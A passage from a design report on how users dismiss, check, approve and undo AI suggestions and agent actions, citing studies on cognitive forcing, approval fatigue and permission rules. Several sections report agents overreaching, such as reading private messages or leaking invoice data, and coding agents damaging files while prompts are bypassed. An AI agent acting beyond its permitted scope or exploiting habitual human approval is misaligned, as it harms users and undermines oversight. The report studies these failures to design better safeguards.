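A chatbot usually replies to a question with one finished answer, while a search engine returns a page of links. In *Position*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that polished answers, like finished drafts, can settle choices that users haven't yet made. A page of results leaves more of those choices open. For the Leeds journey, the page might include the railway's notice about engineering works, which a chatbot could leave out when it answers "Take the 07:33, it's direct."

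But the notice helps only if the user opens it. Users have to open search results, just as they had to open the evidence that Kornowicz put behind buttons, and more than a third of participants did not open that evidence every time. Several results may also repeat the same outdated timetable, so a user who checks three of them has in effect checked one source.

A chatbot can include some of the comparison in its answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which a language model gave reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false. People who saw both relied less on the model's wrong verdicts. For the train, if the assistant had found the railway's notice about engineering works, it could quote the notice beside the timetable entry, and the user would see the conflict without opening anything.

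## Easy dismissal and deliberate friction

A designer can change how much effort it takes to refuse or accept a suggestion, instead of adding options. Easy refusal lets users quickly dismiss suggestions they don't want. Extra effort before acceptance may stop them from accepting a bad suggestion without thinking.

### Three ways to turn down a suggestion

Dismissing a suggestion means getting rid of it without accepting it. Suppose the assistant shows a card that proposes the 07:33 train to Leeds. The user can ignore the card, reject it by pressing "No thanks", or switch off travel suggestions. A user who ignores the card may never have seen it. Switching off travel suggestions also blocks all later ones, including any the user would have found useful.

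Correcting an output differs from dismissing it because the user keeps the output and changes part of it, such as the date on a card. Undoing reverses an action the assistant has already taken. Closing a card headed "Booked" dismisses the notice but does not cancel the ticket.

A user can refuse a suggestion by ignoring its card only if the assistant takes no action without a response. At level 6 of the ten-level scale, the assistant buys the ticket unless the user objects in time, so ignoring the card has the same effect as accepting it.

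### Microsoft's guideline

The best-known advice on dismissal is "Make it easy to dismiss or ignore undesired AI system services." It is the eighth of 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), by a group led by Microsoft researchers. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) repeats it in the same words.

Amershi and colleagues collected 168 candidate guidelines from industry guidance, public articles and research papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped those that were too vague, too specific or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of the 20 in 13 products, and merged, removed and split guidelines until they had 18. At first, a single guideline covered calling up the AI, dismissing it and correcting it. The team split it into three so that a designer could check each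 one.

Next, 49 design practitioners searched 20 popular products and found 313 places that followed the guidelines and 277 that broke them. Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wording of nine revised guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight. These tests show that practitioners could mostly understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products. The tests did not measure whether people make better decisions with a product that follows the guidelines.

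The practitioners' examples cover all three kinds of dismissal. One online shop put its recommendations far enough down the page that customers could scroll past them. A social network let users hide a suggested advertisement through a menu in its corner, and a voice assistant stopped listening if the user said "never mind" or stayed silent. Among the bad examples, a phone keyboard offered words that the user could remove only by closing the whole keyboard, a navigation app suggested places from the user's calendar with no way to delete them, and an activity tracker gave no clear way to turn off step counting. The complaint about the tracker arguably belongs under guideline 17, which is about providing global controls over what a system monitors and how it behaves.

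### Vanishing text and blocking boxes

Grey text that completes a sentence in an email is about the easiest suggestion to dismiss. The user presses one key to accept it, and it disappears if they type something else, so dismissing it takes no extra action. By contrast, a dialog box that requires an answer stops the user's work until they press a button.

A box is harder to miss than grey text, and it records the user's response. When grey text vanishes, the software has no record of whether the user disliked it, was in a hurry or never read it. But a click on "No" doesn't prove that the user read the question either. A box makes sense when missing the message would do more harm than the interruption. On Friday morning, it would be justified for the news that the railway has cancelled the 07:33, but not for the offer of a cheaper seat.

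### Choosing the moment

A proactive assistant makes suggestions that nobody asked for, so its designer also has to decide when they appear. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of one such assistant in Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, where some of the researchers work. Fifteen professional developers did their ordinary work for five days while the assistant offered to improve their code quality. It made these offers when a developer's request to the AI seemed unclear, right after a developer declined an AI edit, and after a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history.

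The logs contain 229 offers. Developers opened 52% of those that followed a commit and 46% of those that followed an unclear request. Of those that followed a declined edit, they opened 31% and actively dismissed 62%. One developer said that these offers felt "like advertisement". Someone who has just turned down one AI edit has to refuse a second time.

The offers differed in more than timing, though. After a commit, the assistant proposed a review of finished work, and after a declined edit it proposed more help with something the developer had just rejected. The notices also appeared in different parts of the screen. Developers could also open an offer without accepting the advice. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

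Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a proactive suggestion, compared with 101 seconds in conversations they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret the shorter time as a sign that the proactive suggestions fitted the work better. It could also mean that developers checked them less carefully. The figures exclude unused suggestions.

Even a small notice can annoy users. One participant said the suggestions were "not always necessary" and that "dismissing the dialog is annoying", while another wanted a review after every commit. In earlier interviews, seven JetBrains developers found it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself. They preferred a light cue near the cursor that they could choose to open. They also said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved. Software that learns from dismissals could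 therefore stop offering useful advice just because it came at a bad time.

### Choices that nobody notices

Easy dismissal doesn't help when the user hasn't seen the AI's choice. Glassman and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, object that existing guidelines, including Microsoft's, focus on recovering from an AI's choices. People can recover from a choice only if they notice it and have enough context to judge it.

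Suppose the assistant summarises the conditions of the Leeds ticket as "Reserved seat, valid on the 07:33 only, sent by email." It leaves out that the railway gives no refunds, which is the one condition that matters because the user's meeting may well move to another day. The summary has a close button, an edit button and a link to the full conditions, so it meets the guidelines on dismissal and correction. But every statement in it is true, so the user has no reason to use any of these controls. Only the link would reveal the refund rule, and following it means reading the text that the summary was supposed to replace.

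Glassman came across a real case while looking up how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. Google's AI answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for age groups over 35. A second box further down showed the same figures, which looked like confirmation but came from the same web page. Neither answer mentioned that the page described pregnancies from assisted reproduction, where clinics often transfer more than one embryo, or that it gave an even higher rate for women under 35.

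In another search, two answers about the daily dose of folate in pregnancy differed by a factor of ten. Glassman therefore opened both sources and found that one dose applied only to higher-risk pregnancies. Glassman noticed the missing context because the two answers conflicted on the same screen, whereas the answers in the search about twins agreed.

Glassman and Kummerfeld recommend a display that keeps the whole document and makes the more important words stand out, so that people can skim without losing any text. The refund rule would still be on the screen, though perhaps in pale grey. They acknowledge that people can overlook text that is on the screen. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) applies the same idea to law, where even the difference between "will" and "shall" can matter.

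### Adding effort to acceptance

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice. It comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who may be settling on an answer too quickly.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested deliberate friction on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by flavour and carbohydrate content. It misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

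The experiment had three forcing designs. In one, participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues compared these with a no-AI condition and two designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately. One of those two also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The table gives the results for the ingredient to remove.

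| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong. People without AI still did much better on those meals. When the answer also had to include the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

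Forcing also made almost no difference on average across all the meals. Since people caught more of the AI's errors, they must have done a little worse when it was right. The averages imply that in those cases they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. Second opinions likewise reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance in the film-review experiments.

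Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate ones. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, though not significantly. Across the designs, people tended to handle wrong advice best when using the ones they trusted and liked least. A company that picks its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to discard the designs that better protect users from wrong advice.

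Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people above the median. Among those below it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so the unequal benefit appears mainly in the harder, complete answer. The group that gained more liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the other group rated the two about equally.

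### Later tests

A gentler form of cognitive forcing gives people only part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which cites the experiment, full explanations reduced it more. That would fit the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a highlighted path made errors easy to see. Hiding half of such a path makes people think, but it also removes half of what they could check.

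*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which making people reply to a warning failed to help. The 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without a warning, they followed the chatbot's steering in 71.7% of decisions. They followed it in 53.7% when a warning they could simply dismiss appeared at the moment of manipulation. When they had to write a reply to the same warning, they followed the steering in 63.0% of decisions, which was not significantly different from no warning. The researchers had predicted that the written reply would give the strongest protection.

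The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, and each group had only 30 people, so the reply may have had no effect. The choices were also hypothetical, so the half of the unwarned group who picked the overpriced hotel did not have to stay there.

Participants in the experiment could flag messages that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any, including most of those whose choices improved. This also bears on the noticing objection, because people may not need to identify a manipulation themselves if they are warned in time. Warning them about the missing refund rule would take a second program that compares the summary with the full conditions, and that program could also make mistakes.

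How well cognitive forcing works may depend on the question people must answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if a key step were different (the "what if" question), some did both, and some did neither. Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the "what if" question, yet participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

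Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, it differed significantly only from the "what if" question, and no version differed significantly from having no question. Their adjusted model associates the question about assumptions with less accurate feedback than no question, the opposite of the raw averages. The model also reverses the raw differences between tasks, so its outcome may be mislabelled. If so, the model is evidence in favour of the question about assumptions.

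Requiring effort from users can also make them rely on the AI more later. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), some participants had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. Writing first did not offset the damage that the AI's invented statements did to the quality of the work, and participants relied on the AI more once they no longer had to do it. The researchers suspect that people were making up for the earlier effort. They recommend requiring this kind of effort only when the AI is not highly confident, which would save time but leave users unprotected against confident mistakes.

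### Does any interruption work?

In a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman says she is somewhat disappointed by results of this kind. If people decide better once something interrupts them, an experiment may show only that they had not been paying attention. Hullman therefore finds forcing more useful as a baseline. A plain interruption shows how much attention alone can improve decisions, and a more sophisticated explanation or display should have to improve on that.

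The 2021 experiment fits this view, since its three forcing designs did not differ significantly and one of them was just a 30-second wait. The experiment doesn't prove the view, because each design also gave people a chance to form their own answer. A fair test of a new explanation for the Leeds train would compare it with a pause of the same length and no explanation.

Hullman also expects the harder problems to involve people who already think carefully but start from a mistaken belief. A pause would do little for a user who reads the timetable, sees the change at Doncaster and books anyway because they are sure the assistant has newer information. *AI Watchdog* and the study by Ghosh and colleagues suggest a further limit to deliberate friction, because versions that demanded extra thought showed no clear benefit over those that didn't.

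### Alerts that doctors click away

People can end up overriding most of the warnings they see every day, as happens with hospital prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, the software shows a warning, which the doctor can override or heed by changing the order. Nanji and colleagues, in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), examined three years of such warnings at a large American teaching hospital. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 73.3% of the warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate.

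Out of every 100 alerts, prescribers overrode roughly 44 for good reason and 29 without one. The high override rate therefore partly reflects unhelpful alerts, not just carelessness. But when unhelpful alerts are frequent, people get used to dismissing them with a quick click, and they then dismiss important ones the same way. People who supervise agents may form a similar habit with requests for approval.

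This makes both remedies harder to apply. If the software makes alerts easy to override, doctors can start overriding them automatically. If it requires a typed reason each time, doctors spend effort on dozens of needless alerts and may learn to type the shortest reason the software accepts. Showing only the alerts likely to change a prescription would reduce both problems, but it would also leave some real dangers unflagged.

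### When both answers should cost the same

Making one response to a suggestion take more effort pushes people towards the other, whether or not it is right. If users must write a justification only when they accept a suggestion, those with an accurate assistant may do worse, just as they can after a warning that makes them suspicious of all its advice.

Accepting and rejecting a suggestion should therefore take about the same effort when either mistake could do serious harm and the designer has no good reason to favour one answer. For example, a doctor may leave a patient in pain by heeding a drug interaction warning, or cause a bleed by overriding it. If the interface requests a reason for either choice, it should request one for both. Preselected options break this rule because refusing them takes more work than accepting them.

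Accepting and dismissing a suggestion can reasonably take different amounts of effort when one mistake is much worse or harder to reverse than the other. Buying a non-refundable ticket for the 07:33 train should take an extra step because the user can't get the money back, whereas a user who declines the train can usually come back to it. For an alert about a severe allergy, overriding the alert should take the extra step.

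Whether an extra step is worthwhile also depends on how serious the mistakes are. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and the user must spend 20 seconds checking each one. The user catches four of the wrong suggestions but also rejects five good ones. If each wrong suggestion would have wasted half an hour and each good one would have saved five minutes, the checks prevent two hours of wasted time. They take about 33 minutes and lose 25 minutes of help, so they are worthwhile. If the suggestions are phrases in an email and a bad one takes a minute to fix, the checks save four minutes of fixing but still take about 33 minutes.

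## Approval prompts, previews and undo

An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or deny an action before the agent carries it out. Agents usually show one before an action such as buying a non-refundable ticket. A preview shows what an action will change before it happens, for example by displaying the finished email or the total charge. Undo reverses an action afterwards.

Approval prompts, previews and undo each draw the line between proposal and action in a different place. With an approval prompt, the action remains a proposal until the user presses "Allow". This protects users only if they are there to answer, read the request and can tell from it what will happen. A preview doesn't stop the action by itself, so designers usually place it above an "Allow" or "Send" button. It works only if the user recognises a mistake on seeing it and the agent does exactly what the display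 shows. With undo, the agent acts first and the change can be reversed for a limited time. The user has to notice the action in time, which requires an accurate report or a receipt, and the system has to be able to restore the earlier state.

Despite its name, the "undo send" button in many email programs holds the message for a few seconds before sending it. This makes it a veto period, like level 6 on the ten-level scale, and it is useless once those seconds have passed. Previews can also show the wrong thing. *Preview, Accept or Discard?* (Berengueres, 2025) describes a mock email program that draws a curved line to the button it predicts the user wants and lets the user accept or discard the click. That could prevent an accidental "Reply All", but it shows only the click, not the message.

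### Do nothing, ask or act

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) analyzes when a system should prompt the user. Its example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, and if it was in between, LookOut asked the user first.

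The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = p × (value if the user wants the action) + (1 − p) × (value if not)

Suppose the values for buying a train ticket are as follows.

| Option | User wants the ticket | User doesn't want it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy it | 1 | −4 | 5p − 4 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.2 | p − 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth a little less than buying a ticket the user wants, because the user has to stop and answer, but much more than buying one the user doesn't want. If p is the probability that the user wants the ticket, buying is worth 5p − 4, asking is worth p − 0.2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking is therefore better than doing nothing when p is above 0.2, and buying is better than asking only when p is above 0.95. If the user types "The 07:33 looks best" and the assistant is 90% sure that this is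 an order, asking is worth 0.7 and buying 0.5, so it should ask.

Now suppose the railway allows free cancellation for an hour, which reduces the loss from a wrong purchase from 4 to 0.5. Buying is then worth 1.5p − 0.5, which is better than asking when p is above 0.6. At 90%, the assistant should buy the ticket without asking and tell the user how to cancel it, even though its guess is no more accurate than before.

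The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that doing nothing does more harm when the user is in a rush, which lowers the threshold for acting, while an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut let users enter their own values for these outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing.

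LookOut's "action" produced an appointment form that the user could still edit before saving, which makes it closer to a suggestion in this report's terms. A wrong guess only briefly annoyed the user, so LookOut could act on much weaker evidence than a current agent that can make purchases.

### Standing rules and case-by-case approval

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them ("overreach"), such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

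One group approved or denied each of the 18 actions. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

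| | Case-by-case approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than case-by-case approval after adjustment for the particular actions and their order. They blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design, so the stricter designs did not get their results by blocking everything.

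The rules participants chose explain much of this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until a prompt appears. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under standing rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

People with standing rules approved each of the seven actions more often than people in the other groups did. They approved reading private messages 74% of the time, compared with 35% under case-by-case approval and 43% under model review. Part of the gap could arise because participants who had chosen "never", who were probably the most cautious, did not get a prompt. But this can't explain all of it, because even when the actions that a rule settled without a prompt are counted, the group approved 133 of 245 overreaching actions (54%), a higher share than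 in either of the other groups.

Yan could not establish why people approved more after writing rules. People may have taken a prompt as a sign that the rules were working, and paid less attention to its contents.

An assistant can also overreach without causing harm. Everyone in the rules group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and a traveller might well welcome the call. Some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance too. However, participants had answered questions about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, someone who had said "never" to such an action later got a prompt about it, and in 24 of these they allowed it. They may have had good reasons to reconsider or may have pressed the button without much thought.

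Private information is the category where participants most clearly missed a chance to prevent overreach. Both actions in it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask", presumably because they did not know what would come up that day and thought it prudent to decide later. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so "ask" also left them feeling safe.

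No real money or data was at risk, and the study lasted about eleven minutes. Yan also assigned all the last recruits to the rules group to even up the numbers. Among earlier recruits, the shortfall against case-by-case approval was larger, at 25.0 points.

A rule for all spending or all deletion may be too broad for anyone to commit to. Coding agents have a similar problem with "Always Allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search the sales folder for prices, tires of the prompts and chooses "Always Allow". The permission covers every use of the search tool, so the agent can later search the user's whole home directory without asking. Li and colleagues built prompts that offer narrower permissions, such as searches within the current folder only. In a test with 16 people, participants granted these narrower lasting permissions 3.5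 times as often as the broad kind, and 15 preferred the new prompts. This is evidence that people will commit to a rule if it is narrow enough, but not that they choose the right rules.

### Habitual approval

Repeated prompts can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful user would approve those too. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they are willing to refuse. But a plan is also easier to reject, because it can be safe and still not be what the user wanted.

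Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click, in which case fatigue accounts for only part of the decline.

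Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In Yan's experiment, model review did no better than asking about everything, because the model referred every overreaching action to a person, who then approved nearly half of them. Anthropic's check instead blocks the command, and Claude then usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Dangerous commands are also easier to define in advance than unwanted purchases, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how well such a check would have prevented Fowler's egg purchase.

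In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher because people tend to overstate their own diligence. One interviewee complained that constant approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

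In the same survey, though, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if users can tell from the request that it is dangerous.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Another prompt asked the user to approve several lines of dense code that only replaced one word in a file.

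In 80 of the 105, the user had removed the prompts by approving actions automatically, for instance by switching on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with permission prompts bypassed. The 290 reports, like the incident databases, don't show how often damage occurs.

### What the approval screen shows

More informative prompts should help if uninformative ones are part of the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four approval screens. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and some steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so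 nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The next added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. Another added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether this broke the user's instruction.

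Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen, made 12 decisions each, which gave 960 in total. Half the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

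Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is less certain that the stated consequence reduced unsafe approvals further than the log did. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the stated consequence than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also decided about five seconds faster with the stated consequence. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

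Even with the best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew their only job was to judge requests. Ordinary users would also see far fewer unsafe requests. If 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and users decided as the participants did, replacing the short description with the stated consequence would prevent about three unsafe actions. Users would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and take nearly five hours longer. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers but plainly isn't for file searches.

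### How often to check

For long tasks, designers also have to decide where to put the prompts. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents that let them confirm the result only at the end. When something was wrong, they usually looked back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight were unhappy with this. Checking every step wasn't attractive either, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

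Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimise the total expected time. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first error comes at step m is:

p^(m − 1) × (1 − p)

For each possible position of the next check, the model multiplies the chance of a first error at each step by the time it would take to find and correct the error and redo the affected work. It then adds the time for the check and the rest of the task. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest total time.

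Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a ten-step trip booking. If the only check comes at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. An extra check after step 5 reduces that to four. If the mistake comes at step 9, the agent has to redo two steps either way, and the extra check only narrows the search for the mistake.

The experiment followed the same pattern. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The checks saved about 29% of the time when errors came early and about 2% when they came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when they came late.

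Six of every seven trials contained an error, which favors any method of catching errors. The researchers set the agent's accuracy between 87.5% and 93% per step. At 90%, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time. At 99%, it does so about 90% of the time, and most of the extra checks would find nothing. The model also counts only the time that checks and errors take, and it assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. That assumption fails for a payment to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

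### An email, a file and a payment

How much each device can do depends on the action.

| | Preview | Confirmation | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | Shows the wording, recipients and attachments | Stops a message the user did not mean to send | Works only before the message leaves. After that, the user can send a correction |
| Edited file | Shows the old and new lines together | Adds little if undo works, and becomes tiring over many edits | Restores the old version, if the system kept it |
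| Payment | Shows the payee, the full total and the refund terms | Gives the user a last chance before the money leaves | Depends on a refund, which the payee may refuse or reduce |

For email, the preview matters most. A confirmation prompt that shows only "Send email to Sam?" would not have satisfied P18 in the OpenClaw study, who regretted delegating because they had not seen the wording. An agent also cannot make someone forget a message they received by mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes the same point about public posts, which readers may remember after the agent has deleted them.

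Undo works best for files. A programmer can let an agent make forty edits, look at the result and restore the old version of anything that went wrong. Forty confirmations would take longer and, judging by evidence from Claude Code, the programmer would pay little attention to the last of them. Undo cannot reverse a disclosure, however. If an agent has sent a password to a stranger, restoring the file that held it doesn't help, and the user has to change the password.

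A payment needs both a preview and a confirmation. The preview has to show the final amount, including fees like those that more than doubled Fowler's egg bill. A refund helps, but it doesn't count as undo because it may take days and may not include the fee.

Between reversible and irreversible actions, *Task-State Governance* places "compensatable" ones, which have lasting effects that a second action can offset, as when a cancellation notice follows a mistaken message. Clearing a draft is fully reversible, whereas the paper counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. An "Undo" button that requests a refund should therefore be labeled "Request a refund".

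### Why undo has to be built in

An agent can't make an action reversible after carrying it out. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as reversible if a second action exists that would return the world to its state before the first. Whether one exists depends on the action and the system it changed, not on the agent's capability. For example, overwriting a file is reversible if the old contents were saved beforehand.

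The paper also separates changes to the world from changes to what the agent knows. Software can always remove changes to what the agent knows by cutting the end off the conversation. But if a user deletes the message "Book the 07:33" from a chat, the ticket stays booked unless the software also cancels it, even though the user might expect the booking to disappear with the message.

For tasks with several steps, designers can borrow the saga pattern from databases. *Revisable by Design* traces the pattern to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each step has a compensating step. If an agent books a train and then a hotel, and then finds that the meeting has moved, it cancels the hotel and the train. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adopts this pattern but requires explicit authorisation before any step that has no compensating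 step, such as sending an email.

The system in which the agent works has to provide the means of undoing an action. *Can You Undo It?* sorts actions into five classes by how far a user could recover from them and, by default, asks for approval in the three where recovery is hardest. But its classifier does not make backups or stop a restore from overwriting changes a colleague has since made to the file. Without those protections, the label "reversible" is wrong, and research systems, at least, often lack them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other records between sessions, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

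Zhong and colleagues built undo into a file system called YoloFS. The agent appears to edit and delete files as usual, but its changes go to a separate area and the originals stay intact. At the end the user reviews the changes and commits or discards them, and the agent can't commit its own work. This also makes the preview more reliable, because it lists changes the agent has already made in the separate area, whereas an ordinary prompt shows a command and leaves the user to predict its effects. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because a read can't be undone.

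Zhong and colleagues tested this approach on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the separate area where the user could still reject them. Users might not catch these changes, though, since committing a long list unread is little safer than pressing "Allow" without looking. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

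### The cost of asking too often

Deciding on actions one by one takes time. Participants in Yan's case-by-case group spent about eight seconds on each action. At that rate, a user would spend about 40 minutes on a session in which the agent takes 300 actions.

The larger cost is that the answers get worse. In the ticket example, the −0.2 for asking about an unwanted purchase covers only the bother of saying no. Suppose that users instead approve a share r of unwanted purchases. Each of those costs a further 4, so asking is then worth:

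0.8p − (0.2 + 4r)(1 − p)

With r at 0.4, about the rate at which Yan's case-by-case group approved overreach, asking is the best choice only when p is between about 0.69 and 0.92, compared with 0.2 to 0.95 originally. For an assistant that is 50% sure, doing nothing is now better than asking. Once r passes 0.75, asking is never the best choice. Anthropic's testers were above that threshold, approving 86% of the dangerous commands.

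Those rates come from different tasks, so the thresholds are only illustrations, but they show why a designer can't assume that adding a prompt for a trivial action improves safety with no downside. If the extra prompt makes users quicker to approve everything, it raises r for a later payment.

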